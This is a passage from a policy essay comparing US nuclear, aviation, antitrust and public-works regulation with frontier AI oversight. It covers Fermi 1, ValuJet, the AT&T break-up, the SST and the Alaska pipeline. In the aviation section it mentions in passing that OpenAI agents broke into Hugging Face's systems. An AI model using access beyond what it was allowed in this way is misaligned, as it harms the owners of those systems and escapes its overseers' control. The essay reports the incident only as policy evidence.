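An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed Cisler's plans. On 6 June 1956 it told the AEC that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It asked for experiments on heating and on whether the building could contain a meltdown. It also asked for faster work on a larger test reactor, which was not due to operate until 1959.

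Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, was about 95 per cent confident that he could not say how likely the research was to settle these doubts in time. He was more troubled by the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new reactors always produced surprises, and that many could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the project's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC hadn't decided whether to issue a permit. Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the committee's conclusions to the subcommittee the next day. The AEC's staff had already given Cisler's company a copy of the letter. But when Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked for one, the AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and his staff returned it.

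The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one and issued it on 4 August. The conditional permit let the company build the reactor, but it would need a second licence to run it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit unless it was satisfied on safety. But he thought the problems could be solved and that waiting might delay "a very important program". His reasoning is the best evidence in the case of the dual mandate's effect, since he treated delay to the industry as a reason to start building before the safety questions were answered.

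Three trade unions challenged the permit, partly for political reasons, as it was an election year and they wanted more publicly owned power. A federal appeals court accepted their legal argument in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan held that the 1954 Act let the AEC leave its final decision on safety until the company applied to operate the reactor. The Court didn't rule on whether Fermi 1 was safe.

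In his dissent, Justice William Douglas warned that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Construction had continued throughout the five years of litigation, which supports his point. But the AEC and others also used those years to learn more. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) that new research and experience with fast reactors in Britain, the Soviet Union and Idaho had removed its earlier reservations. It approved operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, half a per cent of the planned maximum.

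### What caused the meltdown

On 5 October 1966 some of the fuel in Fermi 1 melted. A metal plate had come loose at the bottom of the reactor and blocked the flow of sodium. The designers had added such plates late, as a precaution in case fuel ever melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

John G. Fuller's 1975 book *We Almost Lost Detroit* made the accident famous. Touran (2024), in *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960*, rejects the claim in Fuller's title. Touran is a nuclear engineer who sympathises with the industry, but he is mostly right, since the reactor was running well below full power and its containment held. The accident was still expensive, and the company was still preparing to restart the reactor more than three years later, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed its plans in *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). Fermi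 1 ran again briefly and closed permanently in 1972.

The dual mandate probably didn't cause the meltdown. The committee's worries in 1956 were about heating and containment, and research had resolved them. The meltdown came from the kind of trivial detail Brooks had feared. A regulator with no duty to promote the industry would have had the same data in 1962 and might well have issued the same licence.

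The mandate helps explain why the AEC issued the permit so early and resisted publishing the committee's doubts. It also affected how much risk the public faced. Whatever the experiments showed, some committee members wanted a prototype at a remote site such as the Idaho desert, where a meltdown would have threatened far fewer people. A regulator that did not also have to build an industry would have found it easier to agree.

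But combining promotion and regulation had an advantage. A separate regulator would have been more impartial but might have known less, because the AEC owned the laboratories that did much of the missing research. The AEC's licensing staff had no research capacity of their own and relied on the agency's reactor developers, the company and the outside experts.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the end of the AEC

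After the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970, the AEC wrote compliance rules that minimized extra work. Its licensing boards didn't have to consider a plant's environmental effects unless somebody raised them, and could rely on other agencies' certificates for matters such as water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court.

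They won on 23 July 1971. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the AEC had to make its own assessment of environmental costs against benefits for every plant, even if nobody objected. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman the next month, decided not to appeal. Licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half while the AEC rewrote its rules.

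The AEC read the law narrowly because it feared delays to new power stations, not because it lacked knowledge. It was already well understood that a nuclear plant warms the water it discharges. The court never found that Calvert Cliffs was dangerous, but it held up an entire priority industry by enforcing the duty to look at the evidence. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres tells agencies to find ways around full reviews under the same Act.

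The AEC lost more credibility in 1972 and 1973, when scientists from its own laboratories testified at public hearings that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Some said their managers had discouraged them from speaking up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. The NRC took over licensing, and another agency took over research, promotion and weapons.

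After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, despite the separation. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept their habits after the statute changed.

### Aviation before and after ValuJet

Clayton's account of aviation is accurate but incomplete. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the commerce secretary both to foster aviation and to license pilots and certify aircraft. Much of the industry had asked for regulation because passengers' fear of flying hurt business.

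In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which set up what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Act required the agency's head both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. An airline couldn't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA had certified the design, and in an emergency the FAA could ground aircraft at once, without a hearing.

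The agency used this power while it had a dual mandate. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and killed 273 people, the agency grounded every U.S. DC-10 for more than five weeks, although a passengers' group had already gone to court to demand this. A regulator with a duty to promote an industry can still halt its operations, at least after a disaster that kills hundreds of people.

A duty to promote an industry may make a regulator slower to act on a warning. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had sent out old oxygen generators without the required safety caps, and they started a fire in the cargo hold. Federal accident investigators had urged the FAA in 1988 to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA decided in 1993 that they weren't worth the cost. In February 1996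 FAA staff had suggested making ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, prove again that it was fit to fly. The FAA let the airline keep flying until June, five weeks after the crash.

The FAA had received both warnings, so it can't claim ignorance. Its dual mandate is one possible explanation, but ordinary safety regulators also compare costs with benefits, and the FAA had too few inspectors for an airline growing so fast. The mandate's main harm may have been to public trust. When Transportation Secretary Federico Peña vouched for ValuJet after the crash, people had reason to wonder whether the government was protecting passengers or the airline.

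Peña then asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only mission. In October 1996, Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and deleted the word "promoting" from its duties, but the FAA must still consider "encouraging and developing" civil aviation.

### How much the safety record helps Clayton

Flying has become extraordinarily safe. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 how many passenger boardings there were worldwide for each passenger killed:

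| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

In the United States, no crash of a passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

These figures support Clayton's claim that an industry can grow enormously while becoming safer. They are weaker evidence about the dual mandate, because the risk fell by nearly three quarters while the FAA still had a duty to promote aviation and by about 90 per cent afterwards. Since the figures are worldwide, they also reflect better engines, radar and training, and the work of many other regulators.

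Removing the duty to promote aviation didn't make the FAA independent of the companies it regulates. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other major regulators had done so. The problem was that Boeing understood its software much better than the FAA did. An AI regulator could easily be in the same position, whether or not the law tells it to promote the industry.

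Clayton also leaves out the compulsory certificates and the accident investigators independent of the FAA that made it safe to promote American aviation. He told CNBC he would rely on existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws for AI, whereas an aircraft design needs approval before it can carry paying passengers.

Airlines also have a stronger commercial reason than AI companies to be careful, because the people most at risk are their customers. By contrast, Hugging Face wasn't using the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. When a product mainly endangers outsiders, its seller may lose less business by being careless, so the case for compulsory rules is stronger.

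### Deadlines for nuclear licences

While Clayton praises a system that combined promotion with licensing, the administration has been moving the nuclear regulator back towards promotion. On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, partly to power AI.

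Trump complains that the NRC guards against tiny risks and ignores the downsides of having too little nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review earns it more money.

The order makes several changes:

- The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. A cap on its hourly fees enforces these deadlines.
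- It must cut staff overall, though the teams that license new reactors may grow.
- The safety panel that questioned Fermi 1 shrinks to the legal minimum and concentrates on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.
- The NRC must reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm.

The complaint about hourly fees is fair, and a company can reasonably expect an answer within a known time. The comparison of reactor numbers is much weaker evidence against the NRC. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for power grew slowly and borrowing was expensive. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 and then took more than eleven years to complete, so construction was a bigger problem there than licensing.

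Congress had already told the NRC, in a 2024 law, not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Trump's order cites that law in making the NRC responsible for "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". NRC officials must again count the industry's benefits when they judge a reactor's risks, much as Vance did in 1956. Their mandate still differs from the AEC's, since the NRC doesn't build reactors or pay for them.

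Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. A commissioner who can lose his job at any time may be less willing to refuse a licence. The NRC has also become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming, taking 18 months instead of the planned 27. Like Fermi 1, it is a sodium-cooled fast reactor. The quick review may have been just as careful, and TerraPower will need a separate licence to operate the reactor. The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue its final new rules.

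The NRC can still refuse a licence under the new deadlines. If it misses a deadline, it loses fees, but the applicant can't build without a licence. The voluntary review of AI models also has a time limit, but no licensing requirement.

### Could a government license AI like a reactor?

Nuclear licensing would fit frontier AI in some ways. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. A regulator could issue one permit for a large training run and another for releasing the model, as the AEC did for building and operating reactors. A federal licence would also give Washington a stronger claim to override state safety rules, as federal licensing did for radiation safety in the California nuclear case of 1983.

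After the Fermi 1 dispute, Congress made the safety panel permanent and required it to publish its reports, so the AEC could no longer keep the panel's doubts from the public. An AI regulator would need a similar panel, and enough computers and staff to test models itself. It would also face the problem Douglas described, since a company that has spent billions on training a model will press hard for permission to release it.

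The comparison between atomic energy and AI is limited because AI is harder to track and control than fissile material. Fissile material is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. If a plant receives 100 kilograms and can account for only 95, they know something is wrong. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would show nothing missing. The government also owned the fuel for every private reactor until 1964, and a reactor without fuel is harmless. American AI developers own or rent their chips, and nobody can recall weights that a company has let the public download.

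Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, because only a few factories make them and officials can count them. But chips have many harmless uses. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them, as DeepSeek did with V3, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen in the same way.

Aviation may be the better guide for regulating AI releases. The FAA certifies a design that a manufacturer will copy hundreds of times, and if a dangerous fault appears in one aircraft, the agency can ground them all. A similar certificate could work for models that customers reach through the developer's computers. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, which shows that an order to withdraw such a model is technically easy to carry out. The certificate would be much less useful for a model already on other people's machines, or for one that does harm during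 testing, before its developer has asked to release it.

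## AT&T: defence importance against antitrust law, 1949–1982

Unlike the AEC and the FAA, the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers had no legal duty to promote the industries they oversaw, but they came under similar pressure from the Defense Department. When they sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in 1949 and again in 1974, the Defense Department argued both times that national security required the company to stay whole. The 1949 suit ended in a settlement that left the company almost intact. The 1974 suit ended with AT&T giving up 22 local telephone companies, which held about three quarters of its assets, according to American Heritage.

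### The 1949 suit and the weapons laboratory

AT&T's Bell System provided most of the country's telephone service. Its local companies connected homes and offices, a long-distance division linked the cities, Bell Laboratories did the research and Western Electric made the equipment. Regulators set telephone charges to give the local companies a fair return on their investment. They had no jurisdiction over Western Electric, so they couldn't easily check its costs. If it overcharged the local companies, customers paid for it in their bills.

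The Justice Department sued AT&T on 14 January 1949 under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolies. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992), the department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing manufacturers. The local companies would have had to buy equipment by competitive bidding, and AT&T would have had to license its patents to competitors on reasonable terms.

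Four months later, President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, where engineers turned physicists' nuclear designs into weapons the military could use. He called this "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T's president accepted, but pointed out that the government was suing to break up the organisation it wanted to hire. Western Electric took over the laboratory in November 1949 and charged no fee. It was also the main contractor for the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles, which it developed with Bell Laboratories.

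AT&T's importance to defence was therefore real, but it is less clear that a break-up would have harmed the weapons work. AT&T argued that its strength came from having designers and factories in one company. But a court could have delayed the separation or protected particular projects, and nobody had asked for a factory to be closed.

### How AT&T kept Western Electric

In early 1952, during the Korean War, AT&T asked the Justice Department to postpone the case until the fighting ended. It said a trial would take key Bell Laboratories staff away from defence work. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett supported the request in a letter based on a memorandum from AT&T's lawyers. He had not checked whether the people working on defence would be needed at the trial. The attorney general refused in April, saying a delay would amount to "a rather permanent abandonment" of the case.

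The Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953, was more sympathetic to AT&T. In June its attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel, T. Brooke Price, at a resort hotel in West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T look for practices it could agree to stop without real injury to its business.

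Soon afterwards Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter opposing the separation of Western Electric. Wilson wrote that the separation would "effectively disintegrate" an organisation essential to critical defence projects, as quoted in Judge Harold Greene's August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. AT&T had written the letter for Wilson, and the House Judiciary Committee identifies the author as Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, who had just spent five months as an unpaid consultant to the Defense Department while still drawing his Bell Laboratories salary.

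The case took another two and a half years to settle. One innocent explanation for the government's eagerness, according to History of Computer Communications, is that Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could. But Barnes was still pressing for the separation of Western Electric in November 1954. Brownell gave the negotiations to Edward Foote, a lawyer with little antitrust experience, who told Price over dinner that it would be "silly to consider trying" the case. In 1955 the FCC advised Brownell that existing regulation could provide substantial safeguards against overcharging. The commissioners had deleted their staff's warning that this depended on vigilant enforcement and adequate resources.

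Brownell then told Foote to settle without separating Western Electric. Every department lawyer working on the litigation opposed this, and the two who directed it refused to sign the agreement. They would rather have dropped the case. A federal judge in New Jersey approved the settlement on 24 January 1956 after a brief hearing.

| What the government asked for in 1949 | What it got in 1956 |
|---|---|
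| Western Electric leaves AT&T and splits into three | Western Electric stays in AT&T |
| The local companies buy equipment by competitive bidding | No such duty |
| AT&T licenses its patents on reasonable terms | Existing patents free of royalties; later ones at a reasonable price |
| No comparable request | AT&T stays out of businesses other than regulated communications |

The settlement also required Western Electric to "maintain" accounting methods that showed its true costs. AT&T's lawyers had suggested the word "maintain", and the company concluded that its existing accounts complied.

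Most of this became public through a congressional investigation, which published its report in 1959. The investigators were not neutral, since Democrats controlled the House and were examining a Republican administration's decision. The Justice Department refused to give them its files, so the account of the hotel meeting comes from an AT&T lawyer who may have wanted to show his employer some progress. But the settlement closely matched the offer he described, and much of the other evidence came from AT&T's own papers.

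The defence argument failed in 1952, when American soldiers were fighting in Korea and the case for delay was strongest. It did better in 1953, as the war was ending, because the new attorney general, Brownell, already wanted to settle. The Justice Department officially justified the settlement by citing regulation of Western Electric's prices. Wilson's letter probably didn't change Brownell's mind, but it gave him a respectable reason to settle and made it harder for the lawyers who disagreed to oppose him.

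### What happened to the patents

The Justice Department won more on patents than it had asked for. But a company that wanted the free patents had to license its own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured whether other inventors used Bell's patents. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The economists matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners, which the settlement didn't affect, and compared how often later patents cited each group. The other owners' patents show roughly how often Bell's would have been cited without the settlement.

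The free licences increased follow-on innovation by 17 per cent, measured by how often later inventors cited the Bell patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. In the version of their paper published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

This fits a complaint that equipment makers made at the time. A free licence to make telephone equipment was of little use when the main buyer, the Bell System, bought from its own subsidiary. Inventors in other industries had free licences and a wider choice of customers. The settlement also kept AT&T from competing in their markets, and some of the 17 per cent may come from that. Citations also don't measure the value of an invention. Even so, the study is good evidence that the settlement helped the wider economy and did little for the market the government had sued over.

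### A second suit, with competitors

By 1974 AT&T had rivals. The FCC had allowed customers to attach other companies' equipment to the network in 1968, and a year later it let a small company, MCI, sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. MCI still needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. MCI and other rivals complained to the Justice Department that AT&T refused them connections, or offered poor ones at high prices.

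The Justice Department sued AT&T again on 20 November 1974, and this time it wanted to separate the local companies as well as Western Electric. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T decided to contest the suit's legality, delay the case and seek help from Congress. Arguments over jurisdiction and documents held up the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months. In 1980 AT&T, the White House and the Defense Department all supported a bill to deregulate much of AT&T's business without breaking up the company. The House Judiciary Committee opposed the bill, and it never reached a vote in the full House.

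The trial began before Greene on 15 January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the suit. His department argued in a study that national security required AT&T to keep running the network as a regulated monopoly, because a single company could plan for emergencies and restore service afterward. The argument was more specific than Wilson's in 1953, and a military planner could reasonably worry about who would repair a line that crossed several companies' territory.

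AT&T offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on how the Defense Department had written it. His ruling of 20 August, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical material and that no one at the department seemed able to check it. The only person who claimed enough expertise was a lawyer. AT&T was the only company that got to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the Justice Department did.

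Greene admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion for decades, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He criticised the defence officials for cooperating with the government's opponent, which he said was not "within the bounds of propriety", but he didn't blame AT&T for helping with the study. A very similar document had gone privately to an attorney general in 1953, whereas in 1981 the people responsible for the study had to explain it under oath.

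### Baxter's refusal and the 1982 settlement

A group of cabinet departments, including Defense and Commerce, recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* says the decision was left to William Baxter, a law professor who ran the Antitrust Division. Time reported that Baxter had said he would "litigate it to the eyeballs". He thought AT&T could use steady profits from local service to undercut rivals in other markets, and he wanted to separate local service from the company's other businesses.

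Baxter had unusual freedom. His two superiors withdrew from the case because of conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. One of them, Attorney General William French Smith, had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary. The Federal Judicial Center says Smith nevertheless backed Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in his own. Reagan could still have ordered Baxter to drop the case but didn't.

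AT&T asked Greene to dismiss the suit after the government had called nearly a hundred witnesses. He refused on 11 September 1981. He wrote that the evidence so far showed that AT&T had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T could still try to rebut that evidence, but its executives now expected to lose.

AT&T and the Justice Department settled on 8 January 1982. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The settlement also lifted the 1956 restrictions, so AT&T could sell computers. Much of the press thought AT&T had won.

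The two sides then tried to avoid a full court review. After the 1956 settlement and a later scandal, Congress had passed the Tunney Act in 1974, which requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest and requires the company to disclose most of its contacts with officials about it. AT&T and the Justice Department claimed that they were only amending the 1956 judgment, and a New Jersey judge approved their agreement within three days. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous", took over the case and considered more than 600 public comments. He obtained ten changes before approving the settlement in August. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

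The settlement dealt with some of Weinberger's concerns. The local companies had to give the government a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and AT&T had to support those companies with research and equipment until September 1987. Customers had more reason to complain, since local charges rose and many were less satisfied with the service. But similar terms for defence could have protected the missile work in 1956 if anyone had tried to write them.

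### Why the second suit succeeded

Baxter's stubbornness mattered, but the attorney general of 1952 had been just as firm, and his refusal protected the case only until the next administration. In 1953 the suit was four years old and no judge had heard a witness, so Brownell could give up its main demand in private and present the court with a finished agreement. By the time Weinberger intervened, a trial was under way, and abandoning it would have been much more embarrassing. Baxter's threat was also credible because AT&T had seen how Greene viewed the evidence.

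Competitors such as MCI helped the antitrust case by supplying complaints, witnesses and lawsuits of their own, which made it harder for the Justice Department to drop the matter. They had also shown that another company could carry long-distance calls. Their existence hardly weakened the security argument, though, because the Defense Department didn't think MCI could replace the Bell System.

AT&T also had its own reasons to settle. It badly wanted to enter the computer business, which the 1956 judgment prevented, and it feared that Congress might pass a law worse for the company than the settlement. Without these incentives, AT&T might have spent years appealing.

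### Would a Pentagon supplier get the same protection today?

Several frontier developers now supply the Pentagon while the FTC investigates the industry. These developers have much stronger competitors than AT&T had in 1953, so the Pentagon could replace one of them more easily than it could have replaced AT&T. But the Pentagon's AI chief has said only three models were suitable for critical work on classified networks. An industry-wide inquiry could also lead to restrictions on all the developers at once, and having several suppliers would then help the Pentagon less.

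It is harder to identify an official like Baxter today. *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust*, a law review article about an earlier political scandal over antitrust settlements, cites reports that the attorney general's office recently overruled the Antitrust Division's plan to fight the merger of network equipment makers Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks. In the Mississippi turbine case, the Justice Department itself argued that xAI was too important to defence for the lawsuit to continue, whereas in 1953 and 1981 the Defense Department first had to persuade the Justice Department.

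Like the 1949 suit when Brownell took over, the FTC inquiry has not produced a public trial. The FTC can close an investigation without a judge's approval, and the Tunney Act wouldn't apply because it covers only antitrust settlements that the Justice Department takes to court. Other plaintiffs are harder for the Pentagon to influence. The NAACP's suit against xAI has survived the government's attempt to end it, and the state attorneys general suing OpenAI don't answer to the president.

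Being useful to the military also protects a company only while the military wants to protect it, as Anthropic found when Hegseth excluded it. A supplier on better terms with the Pentagon could ask its officials to speak to the FTC on the supplier's behalf, as AT&T did with Wilson. The public might learn of such a request only if a congressional committee demanded the letters. Democrats will control the committees in both chambers from January 2027.

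## Supersonic airliner and Alaska pipeline: how Congress stopped one priority and freed another

In March 1971 Congress ended a supersonic airliner project that three presidents had supported. In November 1973 it cleared the way for an oil pipeline across Alaska that environmental groups had held up in court. President Nixon wanted both, but the airliner needed new federal money every year, while oil companies were ready to pay for the pipeline themselves.

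### Who paid for the airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France formally agreed to build Concorde, an airliner designed to fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, who headed the FAA, made Concorde his main argument for an American rival. According to Horwitch, who studied Concorde's part in the American decision, Halaby told President Kennedy that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose its lead in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs, and might come to depend on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft.

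Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner as a national objective on 5 June 1963. He expected development to cost about $1 billion. The government would pay up to $750 million and recover it through royalties, and the manufacturers would pay at least a quarter. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a study for Congress (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), Kennedy thought the companies' willingness to share the risk would show whether the aircraft made commercial sense.

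The contracts weakened this test. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, noted that the government had to refund the companies' contributions if it ended the project for its own convenience. This protected the companies if politicians cancelled the project, though they could still lose money if nobody bought the aircraft.

Kennedy also told Congress that stopping the project might be justified if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft was uneconomic, or if its sonic boom disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is a shock wave heard as a loud bang by people all along an aircraft's supersonic route. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Only 73 per cent of the residents polled afterwards thought they could learn to live with them.

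*Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise governments, describes how the FAA relaxed its requirements when Boeing, the contractor, ran into trouble. The planned weight grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. The expected boom during acceleration rose to 3.5 pounds per square foot, when Kennedy's proposal had already compared 2.5 pounds to close thunder or an explosion. An official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The FAA was supervising the development of an aircraft that it would later have to certify as safe, an even sharper conflict than the one in its ordinary dual mandate. The government moved the project to a separate office in April 1970.

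### The report Nixon withheld

Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials received largely unfavourable reports from its panels, one of which found Concorde's prospects "very much in doubt". The other review, by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead in September, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. By then, *Advice and Dissent* argues, all three of the dangers Kennedy had listed had come about. Kennedy's list was not legally binding, so Nixon could ignore it.

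The White House refused to publish the Garwin Report. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had privately opposed subsidising the airliner in March 1969. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier," and said he would support the president's decision. Two citizens sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. A federal appeals court ruled in their favour on 13 April 1971, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), and the government later released the report. Congress had voted to end the project before the ruling.

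Secrecy doesn't explain why the project survived so long, because Congress still approved the money by its usual wide margin after Representative Henry Reuss obtained the documents of the other review in the autumn of 1969. Withholding the report didn't silence Garwin either. He told congressional committees in 1970 that the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He could make that case without revealing military secrets, but a scientist who helps run the NSA's classified tests of AI models would risk prosecution for describing the results in public.

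### How the money ran out

William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, had been campaigning against the sonic boom in his spare time since 1967. By 1970 his group had allies in Congress and in the new environmental movement. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the project on economic grounds. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

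The House approved funding for the supersonic airliner by 176 votes to 172 in May 1970, but the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 in December. A compromise kept the work going until the end of March 1971. Nixon appealed to national pride, complaining that the United States was deciding "not just to be second but not even to show" (in racing, to finish third). The House refused further funding on 18 March 1971 by 215 votes to 204, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later the Senate also rejected it, by 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, industry and trade unions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The government had invested about $864 million in the project over seven years.

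In May the House changed its mind and voted 201 to 195 to revive the airliner. A week later the Senate removed the $85.3 million from the bill by 58 votes to 37, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so either chamber could end the project in any year by refusing to fund it. Nixon couldn't restore the money with a veto. Boeing was unlikely to continue alone, because Kennedy had started the programme on the premise that manufacturers couldn't afford it.

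### What the United States lost by dropping out

Halaby's warning proved wrong. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, and the Soviet Union built 17 of its Tu-144s. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* says both programmes needed massive subsidies, and six of the Concordes never carried passengers. The United States stayed ahead in civil aviation with slower aircraft such as the Boeing 747.

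The supersonic airliner is a useful counterexample to the race argument, because a rival's determination to build one turned out to be poor evidence that it was worth building. But the case doesn't prove that a country could leave the AI race with as little loss. The government's own advisers had doubted that airlines could make money from supersonic aircraft, whereas AI companies already have many paying customers.

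Congress's vote also had no effect on Concorde, since British and French taxpayers were funding it. But the FAA restricted Concorde in America by banning civil sonic booms over land, which confined its supersonic flights to the ocean. Today American companies are developing supersonic aircraft with mostly private money, so Congress can't stop them by refusing an appropriation. The FAA's ban is a bigger obstacle for them, and in June 2025 Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

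### Why a 1920 law stopped the pipeline

In 1969 a group of oil companies applied to build an 800-mile pipeline from Alaska's Arctic coast to the port of Valdez. Most of the route crossed federal land. The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 allowed a pipeline to use only 25 feet of that land on each side of the pipe, but the companies needed at least 100 feet in total for their construction machinery, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1973). The Interior Department proposed to allow the extra width under additional permits and to grant a separate strip of land for a 361-mile road.

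The Wilderness Society and other environmental groups sued, and on 23 April 1970 a federal judge temporarily forbade the department to issue the permits (*Wilderness Society v. Hickel*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1970). His reasons were that the applications, taken together, were for more land than the 1920 Act allowed, and that the department hadn't fully complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, which had been in force for less than four months.

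The department published its final environmental study in March 1972, and the judge lifted the injunction that August. The appeals court in Washington reversed him on 9 February 1973. Environmental Law Reporter's *Wilderness Soc'y v. Morton* (1973) explains that the majority relied on the width limit alone and declined to decide whether the environmental study was good enough. In April, the Supreme Court refused to take the case.

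The narrow ruling was risky for the pipeline's opponents. If the judges had found the study inadequate, the department could have improved it. But no study could make the strip of land legal, so the companies had to ask Congress for a new law. While rewriting the width limit, Congress could also remove other obstacles.

### How Congress barred further suits

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State introduced the bill. He had fought for the airliner, which Boeing would have built in his state, and had also sponsored the National Environmental Policy Act. Alaska's senators, Mike Gravel and Ted Stevens, proposed an amendment to end the environmental litigation as well. The Senate split 49 to 49 on the amendment on 17 July 1973, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of the pipeline.

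The Arab oil embargo began three months after that vote, so it can't explain the result, but it does help explain the margins in November, when the House passed the final bill 361 to 14 and the Senate 80 to 5. Nixon signed it on 16 November.

The statute, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Public Lands* title, cites the "national interest in early delivery" of Alaskan oil. It removed the legal obstacles in several ways:

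- It directed officials to issue the permits, and overrode any other law on whether they should.
- It let them proceed without further action under the National Environmental Policy Act, so nobody could demand a better study.
- It barred courts from reviewing the permits, even in cases already under way. People could still claim that the bar itself was invalid, that officials had exceeded the statute or that a permit violated constitutional rights, but they had only 60 days to sue.
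- It forbade judges to block a permit until they had reached a final judgment, and let only the Supreme Court hear appeals.

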